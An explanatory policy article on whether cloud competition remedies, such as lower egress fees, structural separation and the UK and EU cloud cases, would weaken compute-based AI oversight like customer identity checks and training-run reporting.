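# Cloud competition policy and compute-based AI oversight: does spreading AI compute across more providers weaken safety governance?

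## AI compute, who holds it, and the two policies in question

AI compute means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. Cloud competition policy uses competition law and market regulation to keep the market for rented computing open to rival sellers. Compute governance uses control over AI compute, or knowledge of it, to oversee AI development. The two policies deal with largely the same firms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest clouds and own a large part of the world's AI chips. Competition authorities want customers to depend less on these firms, while some AI safety proposals would have the firms identify customers, report large training runs and help governments account for chips. Whether success in the first policy damages the second depends on what "concentration" means, since the word can refer to several different facts.

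### Chips, training and the cloud

Developers train an AI model by running a program that works through large amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes (FLOP), and lawmakers use the same unit for legal thresholds. Executive Order 14110, which the US government issued in October 2023 and has since revoked, set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. Once trained, a model can answer requests, which is called inference. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but popular products have to give billions of answers.

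*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by spending more and connecting more chips. They had a reason to keep spending, because under what are known as scaling laws, a model's error falls along a power law as compute, data and model size increase. Performance on any single task can still jump or stall unexpectedly.

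In a large training run, thousands of chips share one computation and pass intermediate results to one another, so distance and slow connections slow the work down. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) therefore assumed that training a large system requires chips in the same place, at least with the technology of that year. Such a cluster is industrial in scale. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking.

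Few companies can afford such plants, and most AI developers rent compute. A compute provider is any firm that makes large-scale AI compute available to customers or to its own AI teams. The hyperscalers are the largest data-centre operators: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, by some counts, Oracle. A neocloud is a newer, smaller company, such as CoreWeave or Nebius, that mainly rents out AI chips. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and some, such as Google, are also compute providers.

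### Who owns the chips

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI compute it tracks in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Peak speed is a rough guide to useful work, since chips differ in how well they suit a given task.

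Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these come from chips Google designed itself. Chinese companies together hold just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 4% of a world total near 20 million. Dozens of other neoclouds probably own most of the remaining Nvidia compute. Some of them build "sovereign AI" projects, which national governments promote and companies usually own.

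These numbers are estimates rather than counts from a public register of chips. Epoch starts with the revenue that chip makers report and uses average prices to convert it into a number of chips. It then divides the chips among owners using analysts' estimates, capital spending and Nvidia's remarks about its customers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Finally, Epoch runs a simulation that varies the uncertain inputs.

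Epoch AI first estimated that the five firms' share had risen from about 60% to about two-thirds, and later revised this to a rise from 63% to 71%. Most of the revision probably comes from a correction in April 2026, when Epoch AI removed around a million H100-equivalents belonging to Oracle that it had also counted under "Other", according to its changelog (Epoch AI, 2026). Both versions show a rise of seven or eight points in under two years, so it is more certain that the share rose than exactly how large it is. It is less clear whether the rise will continue, because Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

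In its figures, Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than to the developer renting them. It applies no strict legal test where a technology firm shares ownership with outside investors. The figures record deliveries to a chip maker's customers, who may need weeks or months to get the hardware running.

### Who uses them

Chip ownership is a poor guide to whose models the chips are training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five frontier developers in December 2025, covering research, training and inference. In the table, SpaceXAI is the developer formerly called xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

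| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Whose chips, mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, with some rented |
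| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | its own |

OpenAI owns very little hardware, but it may have used more compute than Google DeepMind, whose parent company is the world's largest owner of AI compute. The uncertainty intervals for the two labs overlap too much to say which used more. DeepMind's use is hard to estimate because about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommender systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of these systems from elsewhere through the cloud, so a system's location doesn't establish who uses it.

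The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of world compute depends on how many delivered chips were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the operating total at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two, and tentatively concludes that the five developers probably used less than half. Frontier developers also use compute for more than training. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, and the rest went to research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training share went to experiments, not to the final runs that produce a model.

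Use of AI compute may be concentrating faster than ownership of it. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch illustrates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a joint share of 20% and kept outgrowing the world's stock at that rate, they would hold 40% in about two and a half years. Epoch calls this illustration naive, and it assumes the chip industry can supply them.

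### Four things that "concentration" can mean

A claim that the market is "concentrated", or that a remedy would "spread compute out", can refer to any of the following.

- Who owns the chips. The figure of 71% measures this.
- How many firms sell cloud compute. Meta owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute and has no cloud business, so it counts as an owner and not as a seller. A seller, for its part, need not own what it sells: Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and rents it out again.
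- How many sellers one customer uses. OpenAI added Google to its suppliers in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic added CoreWeave in April 2026.
- How many frontier developers exist. Epoch's five are the developers with the most compute, all of them American. Epoch AI (2026) would in principle include developers that compete with fewer chips, such as the leading Chinese laboratories, but has not yet done so.

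Chip ownership, the number of cloud sellers and the number of frontier developers can change independently. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger neighbour. SpaceXAI still owned the chips, but the cloud market gained a large seller and Anthropic gained a supplier. The deal shifted compute from one frontier developer to another without changing the number of developers. Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of Google-designed chips that year. Such a purchase lowers the hyperscalers' share of ownership but adds no seller or developer.

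### Why compute appeals to regulators

Sastry and colleagues find that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

AI compute is detectable because a large cluster occupies a building that may cover several football fields, needs permits and a large power connection, and is usually visible in satellite images. However, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who finds the building still does not know which models are running in it.

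Compute is also excludable. Whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, by cutting the network or the power if necessary. No one can control a published algorithm this way, because anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies.

Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips, look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, and estimate what a cluster could train. Nobody can measure a research team's talent in a comparable way.

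The remaining property is a supply chain that is concentrated at several layers. The market shares that Sastry and colleagues collected date from 2020 to 2023 and are now out of date, but they show the pattern. One Dutch company, ASML, made all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of contract chip production at the most advanced sizes in 2020. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Its share of all AI chips today is lower, since Google's own designs make up about a fifth of Epoch's world total. Cloud computing, the last layer of the chain, had a few large sellers.

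Only this last property depends on market structure. A rack of chips draws the same power, can be switched off in the same way and performs the same number of operations whether Amazon or a small neocloud owns it. Concentration does enhance the other three properties, as Sastry and colleagues say. With fewer owners, an authority has fewer sites to find and fewer firms to question, and a customer refused by one provider has fewer alternatives. A less concentrated market therefore makes the physical properties harder to use but does not remove them. The effect also depends on which layer becomes less concentrated. A remedy aimed at cloud services would not change ASML's or TSMC's position, so a scheme that records chips as they leave the factory would still start with a handful of firms.

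### What compute providers could do for a regulator

Heim and colleagues propose that governments use compute providers as intermediaries in four roles, much as they already use airlines to check passengers and banks to check account holders.

As a securer, the provider protects a customer's models, training data and algorithms from theft through physical security and cybersecurity. As a record keeper, it stores high-level information on who used how much compute. These records help governments see where AI development is heading and let investigators trace responsibility after an incident. As a verifier, it checks the customer's identity, the type of work the customer is running, and whether the customer has reported a training run that crossed a threshold. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off compute when a customer has broken the rules, for example by refusing to run a model that lacks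 a required licence.

Two legal duties depend on these roles. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a provider to verify who its customers are and who ultimately owns them. Training-run reporting requires a developer or provider to tell a government when someone trains a model with more than a set amount of computation. The scheme separates keeping records from reporting them, and a provider might hold much of its information until an authority requests it with a warrant. Chip tracking records who owns advanced chips and where they are. It concerns the hardware more than the customer and needs registries, inspections or location checks.

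The roles differ in how much a provider can do today. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use billing records and basic hardware data to tell training from inference and to add up the compute a job has used. They do not think that, without direct access to the customer's code and data, a provider can confirm what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Their scheme also covers firms that supply compute only to themselves, so a company like Meta could not exempt itself by calling its use internal. This matters because two of the five developers in Epoch's table mainly use a parent company's chips and SpaceXAI mainly uses its own.

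A provider's size helps with some roles more than others. Security has economies of scale, and several developers can benefit from one provider's large investment in it. Enforcement fails if a customer can move its work to a provider that does not apply the rules. Heim and colleagues raise this problem about countries, so they want many governments to adopt the scheme. The problem arises between providers in one country only if the law does not cover some of them or the authorities cannot supervise them all. Heim and colleagues add that there are far fewer providers able to support frontier AI than there are banks, which must already check their customers' identities.

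### The alleged conflict

Cloud competition policy aims to let customers compare, switch and combine providers, and to let new sellers enter the market. It also aims to stop firms that are strong in the cloud from using that strength to win in neighbouring markets, including AI models. Conduct remedies change how a firm behaves but let it keep its assets. For example, a rule might lower egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a provider. Structural separation splits a firm or bars it from owning two kinds of business. The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on the services of companies it designates as gatekeepers.

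Those who see a conflict argue that oversight works because it goes through a few compute providers, so competition remedies weaken it by increasing the number of providers. Sastry and colleagues come close to the first claim when they write that changes in the supply chain could affect how governable compute is, and they mention there that competition authorities were looking into these markets. Heim and colleagues considered whether oversight duties might instead harm competition. They expected a limited effect because the duties would apply only to providers with large-scale AI infrastructure and to customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but they left the detailed analysis to others.

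The argument that spreading compute weakens oversight is too general to test unless it names a remedy and an oversight tool. The remedy must change one of the four things that concentration can mean, and the tool must depend on that same thing, not just on chips being large, countable objects in somebody's possession. The remedy must also weaken oversight more than the concentrated market already does, for instance where a provider would have to police its own models or those of a company it has invested in. For example, lower egress fees may lead a developer to use one more cloud. That could make its training compute harder to add up across providers, but it would not change a registry of chip owners.

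## What cloud competition remedies would change

Cloud competition remedies fall into four groups: conduct remedies, access duties, structural remedies and public capacity. Access duties require a provider to serve customers on equal terms, and public capacity is computing that governments own or pay for. Few of these remedies directly change who owns AI chips.

| Remedy | Who owns the chips | How many firms sell cloud compute | How many sellers one customer uses | How many frontier developers exist |
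|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower egress fees, compatible systems | no change | no change, but entry is easier | rises | no change |
| Fairer software licensing | no change | no change | may rise | no change |
| Equal access for customers | no change | no change | may rise | may rise, if new developers get chips |
| Separating clouds from AI businesses | may divide a firm that both rents out chips and uses them | may fall, if a developer stops renting out chips | no change | no change |
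| Splitting one cloud provider in two | one more owner | one more seller | may rise | no change |
| Public capacity | one more owner, if the state buys chips | one more seller, if outsiders can use them | may rise | may rise |

The table covers only direct effects. A conduct remedy could also spread ownership indirectly if customers moved to smaller clouds and those clouds spent the new revenue on chips. But customers might equally well move from one hyperscaler to another.

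### Making it cheaper to leave

A customer that leaves a cloud provider has to move its data and adapt its software. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a proposal for US legislation from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, distinguishes data portability from interoperability. Data portability lets a customer take its data to another provider. Transferring the data, which may run to petabytes (millions of gigabytes), may take days, and rewriting the software may take weeks or months. Interoperability lets systems at different providers continuously exchange smaller amounts of data. In Ramzanali's example, a life science company that keeps its main systems on AWS, Amazon's cloud, could analyse its business data on Microsoft's Azure, train genomic models on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and run the finished models on Google's cloud.

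In that example, one customer switches from using one provider to using four. AWS still owns as many chips as before and can rent them to somebody else. Egress fees make using several providers more expensive. Abolishing the fees would remove that cost, but customers would still have technical work to do because providers use different interfaces and tools for similar products.

Lower egress fees should make more difference to ordinary businesses and smaller AI developers than to the largest AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were already renting compute from several providers before the UK concessions described below, so the fees had not kept them with one supplier.

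Software licensing is a narrower issue. Many companies run Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the SQL Server database in the cloud. If Microsoft charges rival clouds more for this software than it charges Azure customers, running it on those clouds becomes more expensive. Equal prices would let AWS and Google compete for this work, most of which has little to do with training AI models.

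### The United Kingdom: a recommendation, then voluntary steps

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a market investigation into cloud services on 5 October 2023 and published its final decision on 31 July 2025 (CMA, *Cloud services market investigation*). It found that AWS and Microsoft each had up to 40% of UK spending on cloud services and significant market power. Customers switching providers was extremely rare, and few small or medium-sized customers used several clouds (Mondaq, *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*, 2026). The CMA also found that Microsoft charged AWS and Google much more for some key software than it charged its own Azure customers.

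The investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status". It did not itself impose a remedy, as Steptoe's *UK Competition And Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* (2026) points out. The CMA can give this status to a firm that has substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity, a position of strategic significance and enough turnover. It can then impose binding rules on the firm's conduct.

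On 31 March 2026 the CMA chose a different course. It opened no such case on cloud services and relied on steps that AWS and Microsoft had agreed to take voluntarily. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out the main ones:

- Both firms remove egress fees for UK customers who are switching provider. The exemption lasts at least 180 days and starts when a customer decides to move even one service.
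- Both firms lower the fees for UK customers who regularly move data between their data centres and a rival's.
- Both firms sell direct connections between their data centres, and to Google's, which saves customers some of the engineering work of linking clouds.
- Both firms give customers and competitors a way to request technical information and features that help clouds work together.

The CMA wrote that the effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen" and that managing applications across clouds was still too hard. It also wanted to keep what customers valued, and customers had said they liked the new products AWS and Microsoft offered. The CMA considered speed too, because firms can take voluntary steps at once, and it could still use binding powers later.

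Lawyers and commentators disagreed about this choice. Steptoe called it pragmatic and suited to a regime meant to be more flexible than the EU's. An article on Mondaq raised the question of whether the CMA was making too little use of its new powers. Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, stressed that the CMA had departed from its own investigation's recommendation. The disagreement is about how firmly the CMA can hold the companies to their promises. As the CMA has described them, neither route involves selling data centres.

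The CMA reviewed the steps on 16 October 2026. It reported that AWS and Microsoft had begun connecting their data centres with rivals, starting with Google, and had removed transfer fees for customers who change provider and reduced them for customers who use several. The companies had also introduced AI tools that automate some of the technical work of switching. The CMA still saw barriers and agreed with both firms on two further areas of work. One is identity and access management, the system that determines which people and programs may use which resources. The other is making sure customers can move software they have designed to be portable. The CMA will report again in spring 2027 and may still open a formal case.

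These findings show that the companies changed their terms, but not how many customers then switched or added a provider, which researchers studying AI oversight would need to know. The steps are also limited to UK customers, and Microsoft says some of its changes apply to those moving out of UK data centres.

### Microsoft's business software

The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so it opened a formal case on the company's business software on 14 May 2026. On 16 October, it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that field. Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026) lists the products covered by the proposal as PC operating systems, office software, security software, server operating systems and databases.

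The CMA would treat cloud services, which are not among the five, as an "adjacent activity" where Microsoft could distort competition by using its strength in software. According to Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), designation would therefore allow the CMA to act on the terms for running Microsoft software in rival clouds. The CMA also plans to examine how Microsoft bundles its products and whether other AI companies can compete fairly with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. A Copilot remedy could help rival AI developers win customers, but it would not give them chips.

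The CMA had not made a final decision by early December. Its consultation ran until 13 November 2026, according to Legal 500. It published the responses on 2 December and has until 13 February 2027 to decide, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Microsoft disputes the findings and says its products work alongside competing services. It also welcomed what it called the CMA's acknowledgement that its cloud position does not justify designation, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. Microsoft's reading goes further than the CMA's own statement, which kept a formal cloud case under review.

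### The European Union: binding duties for two clouds

The European Commission opened market investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025. On 25 June 2026 it announced its preliminary view that both services should be gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. Neither meets the law's numerical thresholds. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission instead cited the clouds' size and investment, their large numbers of users and the difficulty of switching. It also found that a provider's AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud.

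Gatekeepers must let their services work with others, allow customers to take their data elsewhere, and limit how much they favour their own products over rivals'. AWS and Azure would also face new conditions, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (2026), but its sources declined to describe them. On 30 November, the sources expected a final decision within weeks. On 4 December, the Chinese technology site ITHome still described the designation as planned. The companies would have six months to comply, so a decision in December 2026 would give them until June 2027.

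AWS responds that competition in Europe is healthy and that the new duties would overlap with existing rules. Microsoft complains that regulators are overlooking the growing power of Google Cloud. This is relevant to AI compute because Google owns more of it than any other company. If the duties applied only to AWS and Azure, Google's cloud would be exempt, and customers who left the other two might move to it.

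### The United States: inquiries and bills

Cloud competition policy in the United States has mostly consisted of inquiries and bills that Congress did not pass. The House antitrust subcommittee included cloud computing in its 2020 investigation of digital markets. Later bills would have barred large platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest, or from favouring their own services. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for public comments on cloud business practices in 2023 and published a report on partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers in January 2025.

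Kirkwood notes that under the previous administration, the FTC also opened an investigation into Microsoft's licensing terms, including how it ties office software to its cloud. The UK case covers a similar subject, but an investigation does not change the market until it leads to a settlement, an order or a judgment. In September 2025, Ramzanali still described the cloud market as unregulated.

### Equal access to scarce chips

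Ramzanali proposes to forbid cloud providers from discriminating in access, price or quality between similarly situated customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use" of their services. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 applied the same idea to railroads, requiring them to charge reasonable prices and banning certain discriminatory ones. Under Ramzanali's proposal, cloud providers would have to stop handing out free credits, reserving limited supply for preferred customers, and giving discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. They would also have to publish their policies on prices, refusals and priorities.

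Such a duty changes who uses the chips, but not how many the provider owns. Suppose a provider has 10,000 free chips, and both an outside AI developer and one owned by the provider's parent company want all of them. Without the duty, the provider can give them all to its sister company. The duty would require it to allocate them by a neutral rule, such as a queue or a common price. The outside developer may then train a model it could not have trained before, and over time there may be one more frontier developer.

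The ban on credits could have the opposite effect on new developers. Free credits tie a young company to one cloud, but they also pay for its early work. A company that loses them is freer to choose its cloud provider but has to find the money elsewhere.

### Separating clouds from AI businesses

Ramzanali's strongest remedy is structural separation. Cloud services come in three broad layers: infrastructure (rented servers, storage and networks), platforms (tools for building and running software) and software (finished products such as web email). Under this proposal, a company that sold infrastructure or platform services could not also own a business in AI models, AI applications or finished software that depends on them. It could still use AI to improve its own operations.

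His sample bill would apply the ban twelve months after enactment and count a 25% holding as control. The separated companies could not share staff or directors. For instance, Amazon could sell its shares in AWS, which would continue as an independent company with the same data centres.

The case for going this far starts with market concentration. By Ramzanali's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have two-thirds of the market for infrastructure, platform and private cloud services and run about 60% of the world's AI data centres. Their market share is close to the combined share of the three largest US airlines (63%) or fixed broadband providers (68%), and well above that of the three largest commercial banks (35%). He argues that a cloud provider with its own AI products has reasons to harm customers who compete with those products, a conflict of interest that conduct rules have to address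 case by case.

He also cites US laws that once barred railroads from owning coal mines, and banks from many other lines of business. He thinks breaking up a company need not destroy value for shareholders, because they receive one asset in exchange for another, and some customers may prefer a cloud that does not compete with them. These precedents show that lawmakers can write and apply a separation, but they are weaker evidence about its effects on AI, where the cloud, the chips and the models may benefit from being designed together.

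Security is also part of the argument, because so many hospitals, banks and government offices depend on the three large clouds that a single failure can disrupt all of them. Ramzanali accepts that a cloud may be more secure than the systems an organisation would build for itself, but each cloud holds so much data that it is an attractive target. He also cites cybersecurity experts who think the market gives the largest providers too little reason to compete on security.

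### What separation does to the chips

This kind of separation is vertical, meaning it splits stages of production but leaves the cloud business whole. If Amazon sold AWS, AWS would stay the same size, the number of cloud sellers would not change, and most of Amazon's AI chips would belong to a different parent company.

Google is a more complicated case because about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud customers and the rest serves Google itself. Ramzanali's rules exempt private clouds, meaning computing that a company runs for its own use, so a separated Google could keep the chips that train its models, and its former cloud business could keep the others. If the chips were split by current use, the world's largest chip owner, with about a quarter of the total, would become two owners with about an eighth each. That would fragment ownership, but as a by-product of the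 rule, and it would depend on how the companies divided the chips.

Under the exemption for private clouds, Meta could go on building data centres for its own AI models because it does not sell cloud services. Other developers with enough money might do the same. Separation would then move some AI training out of the rented cloud and into private data centres, where the proposed duties for cloud providers do not apply. Ramzanali acknowledges part of this consequence.

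The rule could even reduce the number of sellers. The sample bill covers cloud providers of any size. SpaceXAI trains its own models and also rents data centres to Anthropic. If that rental counted as an infrastructure service, SpaceXAI would have to give up either its models or that business. The lease might not count, because the bill uses a technical definition of cloud computing that stresses shared resources available on demand, and leasing a whole data centre is different.

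### Security duties in the same proposal

Ramzanali combines the competition rules with three security measures. First, he would classify the cloud as its own critical infrastructure sector, which would help officials share information about threats and let the Department of Homeland Security track important data centres. Second, he would limit ownership by foreign adversaries and require company directors to be US citizens. Third, he would have Congress direct the Commerce Department to complete a know-your-customer rule it proposed in 2024. That rule would require infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

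Because the proposal has no size threshold, a new cloud would have the same duties as AWS. This partly addresses the worry that a more open market would leave gaps in oversight.

Ramzanali would remove the 2024 rule's requirement to report the training of large AI models. He cites civil society groups who argued that the requirement did not reflect proven risks and would be hard to administer. Nothing in the competition rules requires its removal, so a legislature could adopt the separation and keep the reports.

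### Dividing one provider between two firms

A horizontal split divides the cloud business itself. *Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield and co-author, 2023) argues that compute suits structural remedies better than the other inputs to AI. If a regulator tries to transfer a research team to another company, its members may resign. Data is hard to divide fairly because its value depends on how recent and unusual it is and on what the law allows a company to do with it. Chips and data centres are physical objects that a regulator can count, compare and assign to a new owner.

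Belfield gives the example of a regulator splitting a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centres, adjusted for quality. The adjustment is necessary because a site full of new AI chips is worth far more than an old one that stores files. The regulator might list each site's chips, power supply and network connections, then divide whole sites between the companies so that each could do about the same amount of work. Each company would also need staff, software and a share of the customer contracts, which Belfield argues are hard to transfer.

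Assigning whole sites would keep large AI clusters intact. A developer that trained a model in one data centre before the split could still train it there afterwards, though the data centre would have a different owner. The split would add both an owner and a seller, and none of the conduct remedies does both. Dividing the chips within a site would do more damage because it would break up the clusters.

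Belfield also describes how competition law can stop concentration from rising. When Nvidia tried to buy Arm, which licenses processor designs, it promised to keep Arm neutral towards Nvidia's rivals. The European Commission found the promise inadequate and opened an in-depth investigation. US and UK authorities also opposed the deal, and Nvidia abandoned it. Belfield notes that regulators often prefer structural solutions in mergers because somebody has to monitor a promise about behaviour for years. The voluntary steps in the UK also require monitoring, and the CMA now tracks product development and internal data at two companies.

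### Public and sovereign capacity

Governments can also weaken the hold of large cloud providers by providing compute themselves. Ramzanali mentions two American ideas as possible additions to his own plan: a national reserve of computing capacity and a public cloud created under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industrial production.

The effect of a government compute programme on ownership depends on how the government gets the capacity. If a public agency buys chips and runs its own data centre, it becomes a new owner. If it also lets universities and companies use the machines, it becomes a new provider, and some users gain an alternative to the commercial clouds. If the government instead rents chips from AWS for researchers to use, Amazon still owns them and the government is another customer. An order that reserves part of a commercial cloud for defence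 work temporarily changes who uses that capacity, but not who owns or provides it.

"Sovereign" projects need the same scrutiny because companies usually own them. A national data centre may add a new owner or belong to a firm that already owns many others.

### An example with numbers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 points, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms. CNA puts the global cloud shares for the first quarter of 2026 at 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google Cloud. Their contribution is

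28² + 21² + 14² = 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421 points.

The other 37% of the market belongs to smaller firms. None is larger than Google Cloud, so together they add at most 473 points. The following table leaves them out and shows how several changes would affect the large firms' points. The two shifts of three percentage points are hypothetical.

| Change | Shares afterwards (%) | Points | Difference |
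|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28, 21, 14 | 1,421 | |
| A regulator splits AWS into equal halves | 14, 14, 21, 14 | 1,029 | −392 |
| Amazon sells AWS as one company | 28, 21, 14 | 1,421 | 0 |
| Egress fees end and no customer moves | 28, 21, 14 | 1,421 | 0 |
| Egress fees end and AWS loses three points to Google Cloud | 25, 21, 17 | 1,355 | −66 |
| Microsoft's licences become cheaper on AWS, and Azure loses three points to it | 31, 18, 14 | 1,481 | +60 |

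Splitting AWS has by far the largest effect and is the only change in the table that adds a provider. Ending egress fees does not move chips between providers, and its effect on market shares depends entirely on how customers respond. The licensing example raises the concentration index because the leading firm gains market share, even though customers would have a better choice of clouds.

The index is an imperfect guide to AI compute. It counts sales of all cloud services, including storage and databases, and leaves out Meta, which owns many chips. AWS leads in cloud sales but Google has the most chips, so splitting the largest seller would not divide the largest stock of AI compute. The result also depends on which market a regulator chooses. If AWS and Microsoft each had 40% of UK spending, the top of the CMA's range, those two firms alone would contribute 3,200 points to the index.

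### Which live remedies divide ownership

None of the known measures in the UK or EU cases would transfer data centres or chips. The UK steps concern fees, connections and technical information, and the CMA's plans for Microsoft concern software. The known EU duties cover interoperability, data portability and self-preferencing, but the extra conditions for AWS and Azure have not been disclosed. The American investigation of Microsoft also concerns licensing. Ramzanali's proposed separation and Belfield's proposed split would go further, but only the split is certain to create another large owner.

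The most likely direct effect of the ongoing cases on AI oversight is that more customers will use several clouds at once. Any harm to oversight would have to come from this change, for example if a provider knew less about a customer that did only part of its work there.

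## Identity checks on cloud customers

When a customer starts using a second or third cloud, each new provider has to establish who the customer is. Banks have done this for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government place a similar duty on compute providers. The worry about competition is that a customer refused by one provider can try another.

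### How a check would work

Egan and Heim would apply the full check only to customers whose total compute use passes a threshold. They suggested an initial threshold near the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The provider can calculate a customer's total from the chip-hours it bills.

If the law set the threshold at 10^25 operations, reaching it would take about 2.8 million chip-hours on H100s, each of which performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at peak 16-bit speed. A customer renting 4,000 H100s would reach it in 29 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come on about day 15 and day 23. If the customer had not passed the check by day 29, the provider would cut off its access. These figures are rough because chips rarely run at peak speed and developing a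 model may take two to four times the compute of the training run itself.

In practice the provider would usually know earlier, because chips are scarce and a customer who wants thousands of them in one connected cluster has to negotiate with a sales team. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it, which leaves few borderline cases.

The provider then establishes who the customer is. It collects proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors, and checks them against government registries. It also identifies the beneficial owners, meaning the people who exercise substantial control over the company or hold at least 25% of it. If five investors each held 20%, none would meet the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to judge which of them, if any, exercises substantial control. The customer describes in general terms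 what it wants the compute for and, where relevant, who will sublet it.

After that, the provider records each customer it accepts or refuses above the threshold and watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose. Monitoring use is the weakest part of the scheme, because cloud contracts protect customers' privacy and some services make it technically impossible for the provider to read a customer's data. The provider therefore has to infer the purpose from chip-hours and how the chips are networked.

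Finally, the provider reports customers who match a high-risk profile defined by the government. Examples include a company on a US sanctions list, one with strong ties to a country of concern, one whose funding is unclear, and one that asks for far more compute than today's leading models need. The provider refuses service where a rule forbids it. KYC only identifies the customer, so another law has to specify which customers the provider must refuse.

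Egan and Heim expected the scheme to impose a light burden because it would affect only a few customers at a few providers. They named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle, all of which can afford compliance staff. Their expectation depends on a few large companies dominating the market, and it is weaker now that neoclouds such as CoreWeave also rent out AI chips on a large scale.

### What the law requires today

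The United States has no general requirement in force to verify cloud customers' identities. The closest rule took effect in November 2026 and applies through the sale of chips to foreign data centres.

| Measure | Who checks whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers | proposed, not in force |
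| California's SB 1047 | operators of very large clusters identify customers who could train a large model | vetoed in September 2024 |
| Remote Access Security Act | nobody directly; the Commerce Department could regulate remote use of controlled chips | passed by the House, pending in the Senate |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | foreign data centres screen customers' ownership, and chip sellers obtain the results | in force since 19 November 2026 |

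The 2024 proposal is the most detailed of these. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, set out its terms in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The identity checks would cover any rented processing, storage or networking, however small, including free trials. Providers would collect a name, address, payment source, email address, telephone number and IP addresses from every customer, but would have to verify only foreign customers and foreign owners. They could choose their own methods if these led to a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Each provider would need procedures for refusing or closing an account it could not verify, and would have to keep its records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

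Providers would also have certified their checks once a year and stated how often they failed to verify a foreign customer. These figures would have let officials compare large providers with small ones.

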